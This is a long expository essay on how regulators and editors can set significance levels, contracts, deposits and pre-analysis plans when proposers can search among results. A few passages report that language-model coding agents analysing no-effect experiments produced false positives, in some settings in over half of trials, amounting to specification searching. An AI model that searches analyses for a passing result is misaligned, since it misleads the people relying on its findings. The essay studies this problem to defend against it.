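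The draft's claim that outside forces probably stopped most of the 45 unwritten studies is doubtful. Its own appendix reports that researchers failed to write up 64.6% of studies with insignificant results but only 4.4% of those with strongly significant ones, so many of the 45 probably had results their researchers didn't like. In that case g is nearer 90%, and the one-sided mark should be about 2.6. That is close to the mark for the 0.5% level, which Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a new standard for significance.

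A larger problem is that these records measure how often researchers complete a whole study. A firm that already has its pupils' data can test another outcome in seconds, so its chance of completing one more try is close to 1.

### Correlated tries

Tries on the same data are not independent, but this makes the rule safer. If several measures have already failed and the next one is positively correlated with them, it is less likely to pass than it would be on its own. Let s be its probability of passing given the earlier failures, so that s is at most S. When the search ends at this try, the probability that it ends with a pass is

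gs/(1 − g + gs).

This increases with s, so it is never more than it would be for independent tries. The same holds wherever the search ends, so the overall false approval rate stays at or below a.

For normally distributed test statistics, it is enough that no two are negatively correlated. McCloskey and Michaillat show that this condition holds for a researcher who keeps adding data to the same sample, and typically for one who removes more and more outliers or tries different regressions.

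Some measures do have negative correlations. Pupils who spend more hours on homework may spend fewer in school clubs. But this can do little harm, because the false approval rate cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of passing on each try the firm has time for:

S × (1 + g + g² + …) = S/(1 − g).

With the corrected S, the limit is a/(1 − ag), or 5.2% if g is 0.8. Using exactly one fifth of the level lowers the limit to 5%, whatever the correlations.

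The mark may be much stricter than necessary, however. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments with no true effect. Each model tried ten ways of adjusting the estimate, all on the same outcomes. Depending on the model, 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments gave a false positive. If the ten tries had been independent and the model had reported the best, the rate would have been about 40%.

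### When another try costs almost nothing

The table shows what happens as g approaches 1, for independent tries and a desired false approval rate of 5%.

| Probability of completing the next try (g) | Useless programmes that pass at 1.645 | Pass mark needed (one-sided) | Average tries at that mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 16% | 2.19 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.908 | 36% | 2.59 | 10 |
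| 0.99 | 84% | 3.28 | 95 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 3.88 | 950 |

The pass mark has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Between the last two rows, the average number of tries increases tenfold, while the mark rises by only 0.6.

So far, tries have cost the firm nothing. One more try raises its chance of approval by g × S, so it will keep searching as long as a try costs less than g × S times the value of approval. At a pass mark of 2.31, that limit is about 0.8% of the value, so if approval is worth £10 million, the firm will pay up to about £83,000 for another try. That would pay for many new analyses of an existing trial, though perhaps not for a new trial.

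Coding agents have made such analyses much easier to run. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that they leave more room for hidden choices. The danger also depends on how many choices there are. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are easy to run too, but that standard test sets and metrics limit what a researcher can vary. This may help explain why the ten adjustments above only doubled the false positives, while the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues left free to choose the outcome and the group of participants found significant results in more than half of the trials with no effect. A ministry can therefore limit the damage from easy searching by restricting what the firm may choose.

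Very high pass marks also depend heavily on a correct standard error. If measure bias is as large as sampling noise and the firm's standard error ignores it, as in the earlier case, a useless programme exceeds 3.28 on a single measure about 1% of the time instead of 0.05%. If g is 0.99 and each try uses a new measure with its own bias, about half of all useless programmes will pass.

Instead of estimating g, a policymaker who can see every try could raise the mark as the search goes on. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) built a correction of this kind into an automated search for investment strategies. The system reported finding nothing in 36 of 37 searches with the correction, but always endorsed a discovery without it. However, the search could lower the mark by adding a try with an average result. Setting a minimum for the variance and never letting the mark fall addressed this,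 though with some drawbacks. The count of tries was also misleading because many were near-copies of one another. A ministry would also face the problem that a firm can search before it starts keeping a log.

### Asking for more results

Fishman and Sekeres (2026) model a journal editor who asks for a larger number of favourable results instead of a higher score on a single result. Economists usually support a finding with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with changes such as different control variables or a different sample. In the model, the researcher pays for each check, decides when to stop, and shows the editor only the checks that support the finding.

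*Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* (Sekeres) uses a simplified version to show why a fixed number of checks stops working. Suppose the editor asks for three passes, and each independent check has a 5% chance of passing if the finding is false and an 80% chance if it is true. The editor starts with even odds that the finding is true.

| Checks the researcher can run | False findings that get three passes | Probability that a finding with three passes is true |
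|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 99% |
| 50 | 46% | 69% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 50% |

With 200 checks available, the editor learns nothing from the three passes. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a single significant result from a researcher who can search without limit and publishes no failures.

Passes become informative again if the editor requires more of them from researchers who can run more checks. If the editor requires ten passes from someone who can run 50 checks, only about one false finding in 6,000 will qualify, while nearly every true one will.

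In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb summarizes the full paper's estimate of how far the requirement would have to rise. A coding agent reproduced a paper's main analysis in 14 minutes, about 172 times faster than the 40 hours taken by the fastest human team in a set of replications. The median paper in the sample reported 50 regressions. To keep the share of false findings among accepted papers at 5%, an editor who used to require 50 passes would now have to require about 7,000. Fishman and Sekeres use this figure to illustrate why counting checks no longer works. It is based on one timing comparison and about 100 papers from economics journals.

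According to dyb, they also proved that a stricter p-value is always a worse remedy than requiring more passes. This is compatible with McCloskey and Michaillat's result. A high enough mark can limit false approvals, but it uses the evidence poorly, just as the ministry learned less from the best of ten results than it would have from the average of all ten.

If the same speed-up made every try in McCloskey and Michaillat's model 172 times faster and deadlines didn't change, g would rise from 0.8 to about 0.9987. At the pass mark of 2.31, 89% of useless programmes would then pass, and the ministry would need a mark of about 3.8. These figures are a worst case, because agents speed up the analysis of existing data, where tries are correlated, but not the recruitment of pupils.

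Sekeres suggests that the editor choose the checks. If the editor draws one at random from a list of reasonable checks and it passes, the probability that the finding is true rises from 50% to 94%, however many checks the researcher has run in private. A second pass raises it to 99.6%. This works only if somebody fixed the list before the researcher saw the results. Otherwise, the researcher can leave out the checks that fail.

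It also works only for one finding at a time. Even if the editor sees all 50 checks and requires ten passes, a researcher who can go through 10,000 false hypotheses has about an 80% chance of finding one that qualifies. Sekeres says the model does not solve this problem, because it takes the hypothesis and the list of checks as given.

### Proposers who try only once

As with the Bonferroni correction, the stricter pass mark is hardest on a firm that doesn't search. If its programme has a true effect of 2.5 standard errors, a mark of 2.31 cuts its chance of passing with one trial from 80% to 57%. If g is 0.8, a firm with an equally good programme that keeps running new trials passes 87% of the time at the higher mark. If g is 0.99 and the ministry sets the mark at 3.28, the firm that runs one trial passes 22% of the time, compared with 97% for the firm that keeps searching. The rule still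 limits how often useless programmes pass, but it gives honest firms a strong reason to start searching.

One defence of the rule is that firms that try only once may be uncommon. In a survey of psychologists at major American universities that McCloskey and Michaillat cite, 63% admitted leaving out some of their outcomes, and 46% admitted selectively reporting the studies that "worked". If half of all firms searched, with a g of 0.8, a mark of about 2.1 would keep false approvals at 5% overall. The firm with one trial would then pass 65% of the time.

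That firm can also run a larger trial. To get back to an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 321 pupils per group at a mark of 2.31 and about 546 at 3.28, instead of 200. This is expensive but possible, and because the mark grows slowly, so does the required size. With larger trials, firms with good programmes also have less need to search. If each trial has 80% power, such a firm needs at most 1.25 tries on average, even with no deadline.

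But paying for larger studies leaves less money for other ideas. *The world of research has gone berserk* (2018) modelled a journal policy that requires researchers to justify their sample size in advance. In one setting, the policy raised the reliability of published findings from 76% to 90% but cut breakthrough discoveries per unit of resources by 48%. In another, where journals valued novelty more, reliability rose from 53% to 78% and breakthroughs per unit of resources fell by 44%. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid paying for useless programmes might accept this trade-off, but one looking for a rare programme that works very well might not.

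McCloskey and Michaillat suggest setting higher pass marks for teams with more time, money or staff, since they can search for longer. A small firm that could afford only one trial would avoid the higher mark, but a large firm that chose to run only one would still face it unless it could prove it had run no others.

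## Making an application without merit unprofitable

A firm keeps searching for a favourable result as long as approval is worth more than the search costs. A policymaker can therefore set the pass mark high enough that a firm with a useless programme would expect to lose money by running a trial. Economists call this situation a principal-agent problem because the firm knows more about the programme's merit than the policymaker does, pays for the trial and gains from approval.

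Suppose the tutoring trial costs the firm £500,000, approval is worth £10 million to it, and it has committed to one measure. If the firm knows that its tutoring has no effect, it also knows that its chance of passing equals the level of the test. With a level a, a trial cost c and a gain from approval b, its expected profit is

a × b − c,

which is positive only if a is greater than c/b. Here c/b is 5%, so the ministry's pass mark of 1.645 is just high enough to keep the firm away.

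Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, proved that a policymaker who commits to this level in advance screens out every proposer who knows their proposal is not worth approving. Firms with good programmes still apply, because their chance of passing is higher than a. If firms know the merit of their programmes, the useless ones never reach the test, so a level of 5% does not mean that 5% of useless programmes get approved.

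A stricter test would not deter any more of the firms worth deterring. At a level of 1%, the additional firms that stayed away would be those whose programmes have a positive true effect below about 0.7 standard errors, because their chance of passing would be less than 5%.

The rule also holds if firms can repeat the whole trial and submit the best result. Each new trial costs c and gives a useless programme at most a c/b chance of passing, so it brings no expected profit, however many trials the firm has already run. A firm whose good programme failed the first time through bad luck may well find it worth trying again.

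An earlier version of the paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), explains why low significance levels are hard to justify without such an argument. If the choice of test did not affect which proposals arrived, a policymaker who wanted to minimize the worst possible regret would approve anything that looked better than the status quo, which is a test at the 50% level. To choose the 5% level instead, the policymaker would have to give losses from false approvals 102 times as much weight as losses from wrong rejections.

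Tetenov also considered a policymaker with a definite estimate of how many potential proposals are good. This policymaker would choose a somewhat lower pass mark, accepting a few slightly harmful proposals so that more good ones pass. The more pessimistic the estimate, the closer the best significance level is to c/b. The estimate is hard to make because the policymaker never sees the proposals that the existing test deters.

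### The level for an average drug trial

Tetenov put the level at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last and largest stage of testing before a drug's approval. Slides for a course, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017), show the calculation, which divides an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average gain of $802 million to get 14.9%.

The $802 million is the average spending on research and development per approved drug. Tetenov used it in place of a direct measure of profit because a study of an overlapping group of drugs had found that average profits were about the same. The calculation also assumes that an ineffective drug would earn as much as the average approved one and that approval depends on a single test.

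Drugs vary a lot around the average, and Tetenov had no data on the costs and profits of individual drugs. Average sales for the top tenth of drugs are 5.5 times the overall average. If their trials cost the same as those of other drugs, the level for them would be 2.7%.

### Selection among ten measures

The calculation so far assumes the firm has only one measure. If it can choose among several, a useless proposal's chance of passing on at least one of them must stay below c/b. If c/b is 15% and there are ten independent measures, the Šidák correction gives a level of 1.6% for each measure and a pass mark of 2.14. If the policymaker instead tested each measure at 15%, a useless proposal would pass 80% of the time. A company with the average drug's costs and gains could then expect a profit of about $525 million from a worthless drug.

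| Independent measures | Ratio of cost to gain 15% | 5% | 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.51% | 0.27% |
| 20 | 0.81% | 0.26% | 0.14% |

For ten measures and a ratio of 15%, the Bonferroni correction gives almost the same level, 1.5%, and is safe however the measures are correlated. A proposer who recorded only one measure and has a true effect of 2.5 standard errors passes 93% of the time at the 15% level but only 64% at 1.6%.

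Measure bias also weakens the deterrent. In the trial with 200 pupils per group and τ = 0.1, a useless programme tested on a single measure at a nominal level of 15% passes 23% of the time.

A second trial costs the firm another £500,000, but a second measure on the same pupils costs almost nothing. No fixed pass mark will therefore deter a firm that can keep adding measures after seeing the results.

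### Contracts that pay according to the evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that can pay $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing and an effective drug an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average, so it would not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Choosing among measures has a similar effect to raising the value of approval. If the company could pass on any one of ten independent measures, an ineffective drug would bring an expected profit of $30 million even with approval worth $100 million.

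Bates and colleagues then replace approval or rejection with a contract that limits how much the proposer may earn. It works as follows.

1. The policymaker announces which contracts are acceptable. Each contract sets a maximum income for every possible trial result.
2. The proposer chooses a contract and pays for the trial.
3. The trial result determines the maximum income.

A contract deters proposals without merit if the maximum income from such a proposal is, on average, no more than the cost of the trial. The maximum income divided by the trial cost is then an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the proposal has no merit. A large e-value is evidence of merit because a proposal without merit rarely produces one.

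Here is a contract for the tutoring firm, whose trial costs £500,000. The last column assumes a true effect of 2.5 standard errors.

| z-statistic | e-value | Maximum income | Chance if useless | Chance if good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.645 | 0 | £0 | 95% | 20% |
| 1.645 to 2.326 | 10 | £5 million | 4% | 23% |
| Above 2.326 | 60 | £30 million | 1% | 57% |

The expected e-value of a useless programme is 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 60 = 1, so the firm can expect to earn back at most the £500,000. With a good programme, it can expect up to about £18 million.

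This contract assumes one measure fixed in advance. If the firm could submit the best of ten independent measures, it could expect up to £4.4 million from a useless programme. The ministry can prevent this by basing the payment on the average of the ten e-values. The expected value of that average is still at most 1, however the measures are correlated, because it equals the average of the ten expected values. In the firm's original trial, attendance has an e-value of 10 and the other nine outcomes have e-values of 0, so the average is 1 and the firm may earn no more than it spent. A ministry that sees only the best result but knows there were ten could also safely divide that result's e-value by ten.

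Bates and colleagues proved that deterring useless proposals is both necessary and sufficient for a policymaker who wants the best outcome in the worst case. They also found that the policymaker should usually accept every contract that deters them, because a wider choice attracts more good proposals. The proposer can write the contract, and the policymaker only has to verify the expected value.

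A proposer who knows the proposal's merit, cares only about average profit and could earn at most R does best with an all-or-nothing contract. As in Tetenov's rule, the contract pays R if the evidence exceeds a pass mark set at significance level c/R, and nothing otherwise.

However, with the contract, the ministry does not need to know how much approval is worth. It could offer a licence worth up to £5 million for passing at the 10% level and one worth up to £50 million for passing at the 1% level. A useless programme would at best break even on either. A firm that could serve only one region would choose the first, and if its programme had a true effect of 2.5 standard errors, it would pass 89% of the time, instead of 57% at the 1% level. This is practical for a ministry that decides how much tutoring to buy, but the FDA does not limit drug companies' prices or profits.

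### Three routes to drug approval

Bates and colleagues also calculated whether a company could profit from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules. They assumed that the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Requirement | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
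| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The first and third rows involve the same two trials. Letting the company rely on the better one, instead of requiring both to succeed, makes approval of a placebo 79 times as likely. Bates and colleagues say the third rule is looser than the FDA's typical behaviour, but they cite its approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one insignificant one.

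The last column is probably too pessimistic, because it treats $100 billion as profit, while the evidence that some drugs reach this figure is about sales. The true trial costs could be higher or lower than assumed. Published estimates range from a median of $20 million in direct costs for one Phase III trial to averages of almost $300 million. Bates and colleagues chose a fairly low figure because a bluffing company would prefer small, cheap trials.

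A critique of a similar calculation in The Cancer Letter adds the cost of earlier failures. Of 400 ineffective drugs, 360 fail in Phase II at a cost of $5 million each. The other 40 go through Phase III for $880 million in total, and one reaches the market. That drug would have to earn well over $2.5 billion to cover the cost of them all. This is a good reason not to start with 400 ineffective drugs, but it does less to deter a company whose drug has already passed Phase II by luck. The company has already spent the earlier money, so it only has to consider the $22 million cost of the next trial. With a 2.5% chance of success, that trial is worth running if approval would bring in more than $880 million.

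### When the proposer chooses the size of the trial

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the proposer decides how many people to test. The trial has a fixed cost plus a cost per participant. The policymaker wants to avoid rejecting or discouraging good products as well as approving bad ones.

A product exactly as good as the existing one passes with a probability equal to the level, whatever the size of the trial. Its maker would therefore run the smallest trial allowed, and would break even at the level

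(fixed cost + cost per participant × smallest allowed number of participants)/revenue.

Hossain and colleagues call this the critical threshold. It is Tetenov's ratio for the cheapest possible trial. Below it, no inferior product enters, so there are no false approvals to prevent, and a stricter test only loses good products. The best level is therefore never below the critical threshold. Above it, the policymaker has to trade false approvals against lost good products, and the best level depends on how much each error matters and how many good products there are.

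Hossain and colleagues compared this threshold with public data on three types of drug. For cancer drugs, the median fixed cost was about $650 million. A drug with lifetime revenue of $5 billion would have a threshold between 10% and 20%, and the threshold falls to 5% when revenue is roughly $13 billion. They conclude that the usual 5% level is about right for a drug with median revenue in each of the three categories, but that it may discourage effective drugs with lower revenue.

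This is weak evidence that the model describes drug companies. The data contain approximate costs and revenues, but no decisions by companies to run or skip a trial. The fixed costs include research that a company has already paid for by the time it considers a final trial. The FDA typically expects two successful trials, so a placebo's chance of passing is about 0.06%, not 5%.

In the model, a looser test attracts more products that are only slightly better than the existing one, and these often fail. The policymaker can therefore reject a larger share of good applicants even though more good products pass overall. A ministry that judged the test by this share might wrongly conclude that it had made the test too strict, or that loosening it had been a mistake.

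### Risk, uncertainty and mistaken confidence

A proposer who dislikes risk is easier to deter. Suppose a firm has £1 million in wealth and cares about proportional gains and losses (logarithmic utility). It would spend £500,000 on a trial for a £10 million prize only if its chance of passing was above 23%, compared with 5% for a firm that cares only about average profit. Bates and colleagues showed that their contracts still deter useless proposals from risk-averse firms, but may also deter some good ones. For example, a programme with a 20% chance of passing has an expected profit of £1.5 million, but the risk-averse firm would not test it.

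Shi and co-authors studied risk-averse proposers in more detail in 2024. According to Hossain and colleagues, the results of that study include limits on the share of approved proposals that are worthless. In a second paper, from 2025, Shi and co-authors consider a policymaker who offers contracts to many different proposers and risks setting terms that attract the wrong ones.

A firm is harder to deter when somebody else bears part of the loss. If a grant pays £400,000 of the tutoring trial's cost, the firm risks only £100,000, and the level that deters it falls from 5% to 1%. A ministry that subsidises trials to help small firms therefore needs a stricter test.

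The proposer may also be unsure whether the proposal works. Tetenov proved that the same level is enough if the results are normally distributed, the proposer's beliefs are reasonable, and the gain from approval does not rise faster and faster with merit. The last condition matters for products that occasionally become huge successes. In one of Tetenov's examples, approval is worth 0 to the proposer if the merit is −1, 1 if the merit is 0, and 10 if the merit is 1. A trial costs 0.5, so the test has a level of 50%. A proposer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the merit is −1 and a 10% chance that it is 1 still expects to gain 0.34 from the trial, while the policymaker expects to lose 0.06.

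None of this deters a firm that wrongly believes its programme works, so a ministry should be cautious about relaxing its test to 15% when proposers tend to be overconfident.

### Trials that can stop early

A contract based on a single final result is unsafe if the firm can watch the data arrive and stop collecting them when they look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) solves this problem with e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 for a useless proposal, whatever rule the firm uses to decide when to stop.

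One of their examples can be adapted to tutoring. The firm recruits pairs of similar pupils and tutors one pupil in each pair, chosen at random. Let X be ½ if the tutored pupil improves more and −½ if the other one does. The evidence starts at 1, and each pair multiplies it by

e^(λX − λ²/8),

where the firm chooses λ before seeing the pair's results. With λ = 0.4, a win for the tutored pupil multiplies the evidence by 1.20 and a loss multiplies it by 0.80. If tutoring has no effect, the average multiplier is just under 1, so the firm cannot expect to gain by waiting for a good moment to stop. If the tutored pupil wins in 65 of 100 pairs, the evidence reaches about 55.

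If the ministry pays only at the end, Chugg and colleagues proved that a contract deters useless proposals exactly when the maximum income divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The ministry can also pay in stages, each time the evidence first reaches a milestone. The chance that a useless programme ever reaches evidence of m is at most 1/m, so a payment r at that milestone costs the ministry at most r/m on average. For an entry cost of £500,000, these payments would be safe:

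| Evidence reached | Payment | Largest expected payment to a useless programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £1 million | £200,000 |
| 20 | £4 million | £200,000 |
| 100 | £10 million | £100,000 |

The firm keeps each payment even if the evidence later weakens. It can also change λ before each pair in response to earlier results. By the same logic, it could bet on whichever measure had looked best so far, as long as it chose before the next pair's results came in.

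An earlier version by Bates and colleagues required the number of rounds to be fixed in advance. Chugg and colleagues removed that requirement but assumed that the proposer pays the whole cost at the start, while the earlier version could include a cost for each round.

### When several tests call for a stricter level

A trial may inform several decisions, such as whether to approve a drug for each of several groups of patients. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, asked when a policymaker should correct for this. If each of J tests has a level a and each finding is worth b, a company with a useless drug can expect to gain J × a × b. To make the trial unprofitable, the level has to be at most

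a = C/(b × J),

where C is the cost of the whole trial. If C is the same however many tests the trial includes, this is the Bonferroni correction. If twice as many tests cost twice as much, no correction is necessary.

Drug trials fall in between. Viviano and colleagues used data on 31,000 American trials, in which fixed costs made up about 46% of the cost of an average Phase III trial, and assumed that a typical trial covers three groups of patients. If 5% is the right level for one test, the level for each of J tests is then 5% × (1 + 2.56/J)/3.56.

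| Tests | Level based on costs | Šidák correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 1.4% | 0% |

Larger trials also justify a looser significance level because they cost more. If the right level for one test is 2.5%, the level for two tests would be 1.2% with half the usual number of patients per group and 2.3% with twice the usual number.

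Their second application uses funding proposals for trials of anti-poverty programmes. Testing more programmes in the same trial raised its cost only slightly, so the appropriate correction was close to Bonferroni. An earlier version of the paper, *(When) should you adjust inferences for multiple hypothesis testing?* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2023), gave a significance level of 2.9% for two programmes and 2.1% for three.

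A policymaker can use the same reasoning to decide which tests to count together. Viviano and colleagues suggest correcting for tests that share costs, even if the results appear in two papers, but not necessarily for two separate experiments in one paper.

Unlike these companies, the tutoring firm needs only one success. For that case, Viviano and colleagues found that the chance of any false finding must be at most C/b, the condition used above for ten measures. Their model assumes that the researcher names every test in advance and reports them all, so it shows how strict the tests should be but does not stop a firm from hiding some of them.

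The 2023 version also covers the ministry's situation, in which several outcomes inform a single decision. It recommends combining the outcomes into one index and running one test. If the outcomes are different measures of the same thing, the weights should make the index as precise as possible. If they are separate benefits, such as education and health, the weights should reflect how much the policymaker values each. No correction is necessary, and the pass mark can be slightly lower because recording more outcomes costs the firm money.

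With equal weights and independent outcomes, the z-statistic for the firm's ten results together is 0.29, and it is lower if the outcomes are positively correlated. The programme would fail even at the 15% level, although attendance alone would pass at 5%. An index works less well if ministries with different priorities will use the same trial. The 2023 version suggests a separate index for each ministry, with a correction that depends on costs. No finite pass mark is high enough if the policymaker wants protection against the worst case without knowing which ministry will act, and each finding brings the firm the same gain.

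### Unknown costs and very profitable proposals

The rule depends on the cost of applying and the value of approval, both of which the proposer knows better than the policymaker. If approval is worth £40 million to the tutoring firm instead of £10 million, a useless programme tested at the 5% level has an expected profit of £1.5 million. The level would have to be 1.25% to reduce that profit to zero.

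A policymaker who is unsure of the cost and gain can use the lowest plausible cost and the highest plausible gain. Viviano and colleagues proved that this still deters useless proposals, although good ones will fail more often. They also suggest that regulators could ask companies to declare their costs when they register a trial, since contracts with hospitals and research firms often contain this information. But a rule that relaxes the test for expensive trials gives companies a reason to overstate their costs, for example by overpaying a related company. Viviano and colleagues mention that companies could also present one trial as several so that its fixed cost counts more than once.

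A policymaker who has to keep a conventional significance level can raise the cost of applying instead. At the 5% level, a firm that would gain £40 million from approval must risk at least £2 million to make applying with a useless programme unprofitable, so the ministry could charge a fee of £1.5 million on top of the trial cost. A deposit of about £1.6 million, returned on approval, would deter such an application equally well. A firm with an 80% chance of passing would lose only about £320,000 of the deposit on average, but a small firm might be unable to raise the money. The policymaker would still have to deal with selection under either method. If the firm can choose among ten independent measures at the same pass mark, the deposit would have to be about £26 million.

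Very profitable proposals are the hardest to deter. Hossain and colleagues reply that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because doctors and later monitoring would expose it. The gain that matters is what a useless proposal would earn, which may be much less than a good one would. But this protection depends on someone finding out that the proposal is useless. A tutoring contract that pays £1 million a year for ten years is worth the same to the firm whether or not pupils learn anything. If a review reliably ended useless programmes after two years, using a measure the firm could not choose, the gain from a useless one would fall to £2 million, and a level of 25% would be enough to deter it.

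## Fixing the measure before the data are seen

Stricter pass marks, fees and deposits all have to allow for the number of measures the firm can choose from. The ministry can instead remove the choice by making the firm name its measure and its test before anyone sees the data. Researchers call a document that does this a pre-analysis plan. Olken (2015) explains in *Promises and Perils of Pre-analysis Plans* that such a plan can fix the variables, the rules for cleaning the data and the regressions. If researchers must also report every result they planned, the plan greatly reduces their scope to search for a favourable one. Olken cites a 2012 study in which Casey, Glennerster and Miguel showed how researchers with opposite agendas could have built two coherent but contradictory stories from the same data.

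A plan makes the firm choose a measure before it knows which one's random error favors it most. But the plan doesn't protect the ministry from bias that the firm can foresee. For example, a firm that knows teachers rate tutored pupils generously will choose teachers' ratings as its measure.

### Why a promise to adjust for selection is not enough

The ministry can't easily replace the plan with a promise to discount whatever result it receives, because it doesn't know what the firm had to choose from. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models a proposer with "plausible deniability", meaning that the policymaker cannot tell a result that the proposer hid from one that never existed, perhaps because a school refused to share its records. If the ministry knew which results the firm had, it could demand all of them and reject any incomplete report.

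A discount also makes no use of what the firm knows. The firm may have good reasons to expect an effect on attendance, but it cannot convey them credibly after seeing a z-statistic of 1.83, because a firm without such reasons would say the same thing. Kasy and Spiess proved that without an advance message, no rule can make use of the proposer's private knowledge. Their result assumes conflicting interests. If the firm and the ministry wanted the same thing, the firm could explain its reasons afterwards.

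The ministry may not keep its promise either. Kasy and Spiess assume that it does, and argue that a lone decision-maker with consistent preferences has no need to bind themselves. But *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that a decision-maker may want to depart from the chosen rule once the data arrive. Statisticians often choose a rule because it limits the worst case. Such a rule is also the best one for someone with a particular belief about merit, but that belief is derived from the mathematics, and the decision-maker may not hold it. A drug regulator, for example, might reject a drug that met every published condition.

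The ministry should therefore fix its own decision rule as well as the firm's measure. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) similarly recommends that, before collecting data, researchers write down the policies they are comparing, the definition of welfare, the estimator and the decision rule.

### Which rules a policymaker can implement

The game that Kasy and Spiess study has four steps.

1. The ministry commits to a rule that turns a plan and a set of reported results into a decision.
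2. The firm sends its plan. It may already know something about the programme or about which data it will be able to get.
3. The firm sees the available results and reports any subset of them. It can leave results out but cannot falsify them.
4. The ministry applies the rule.

A pattern of decisions is implementable if the ministry can announce some rule under which a self-interested firm's behaviour leads to exactly those decisions. Kasy and Spiess proved that this is possible if and only if two conditions hold. Given the plan, reporting more results must never reduce the chance of approval:

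a(plan, X_I) ≤ a(plan, X_J) whenever the set of results I is contained in J.

And no firm may expect to do better by sending the plan intended for a firm with different knowledge.

Averaging whatever the firm reports breaks the rule about extra results. Attendance alone has a z-statistic of 1.83 and passes. If the firm adds its reading result of 0.31, the combined statistic is (1.83 + 0.31)/√2 = 1.51, which fails. The firm will therefore leave reading out, and the ministry will not get the average it asked for.

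### Counting missing results as the worst possible

For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess found the best implementable rule. The firm registers any test t that uses the full set of measures and passes at most 5% of useless programmes when every result is present. If the firm later leaves something out, the ministry fills the gap with whatever value is worst for the firm:

b(X_I) = the lowest value of t(X′) among all complete sets X′ that agree with the reported results.

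The argument runs as follows.

1. A partial report must not do better than the complete results behind it. The ministry cannot see the missing values, so the chance of approval can be no higher than the lowest value of t that they might produce.
2. Under that limit, leaving results out never helps a useless programme. If the complete test has a false approval rate of 5%, the rate is at most 5% whatever is missing.
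3. Within these constraints, both sides want as much power as possible. The ministry can therefore let the firm choose the test and set the chance of approval as high as the limit allows.

A firm can still pass when a missing result is assumed to be the worst possible. Suppose it has three independent measures, each with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors. If the plan is to test their average at the 5% level, the firm passes 99.6% of the time with complete data but always fails if one result is missing, because a z-statistic has no lower limit. Requiring any two of the three z-statistics to exceed 1.10 gives the same 5% level. The firm then passes 98% of the time with complete data and 84% of the time with one result missing, because the two remaining results can meet the requirement without the third.

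### An example with two measures

Kasy and Spiess illustrate their theory with two independent measures, one that the proposer has a 90% chance of having and one with a 50% chance. For the tutoring firm, these might be attendance, which most schools record, and a reading test that schools often refuse to hold. Before it writes its plan, the firm knows which measures it will have, but the ministry knows only the probabilities. The table compares several rules for a useless programme and for one with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors on both measures.

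| Rule | Useless programmes that pass | Good programmes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure, pass mark 1.645 | 6.9% | 83% |
| Either measure, pass mark 1.95 | 3.5% | 77% |
| Attendance only | 4.5% | 72% |
| Average of both, missing result counted as worst | 2.3% | 44% |
| Average of the measures the firm named in its plan | 4.8% | 84% |

If s is the chance that one measure passes, a programme passes under the either-measure rule with probability 1 − (1 − 0.9s)(1 − 0.5s). The 6.9% is an average over firms, and at a firm that has both measures, a useless programme passes 9.8% of the time. Raising the mark to 1.95 corrects for this selection, but good programmes then pass less often than they do with a plan.

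The rule that always averages both measures performs badly because most firms lack one of them. If firms register a plan in advance, those that will have only attendance data can name attendance as their measure, and those that will have both can name the average.

In this example, the plan has an advantage only because the firm knows which data it will have. If the firm knew no more than the ministry, the ministry could do equally well by fixing the test itself, though it would have to guess the size of the effect to choose the best test. Attendance alone is best if the true effect is only 0.3 standard errors, but accepting either measure at the higher mark is better if the effect is 2.5 standard errors.

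With ten measures, the differences are larger. Kasy and Spiess found that a policymaker who averages whatever measures the proposer reports approves almost half of useless proposals, while one who insists on all ten approves fewer than 5% of good ones.

### Finding the best plan by linear programming

The firm's problem is harder if it doesn't know which data it will get. It can solve this with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The firm chooses a chance of approval for each possible report to maximize its expected chance of approval, under three constraints: at most 5% of useless programmes pass with complete data, every chance lies between 0 and 1, and no incomplete report has a higher chance of approval than a complete one that agrees with it.

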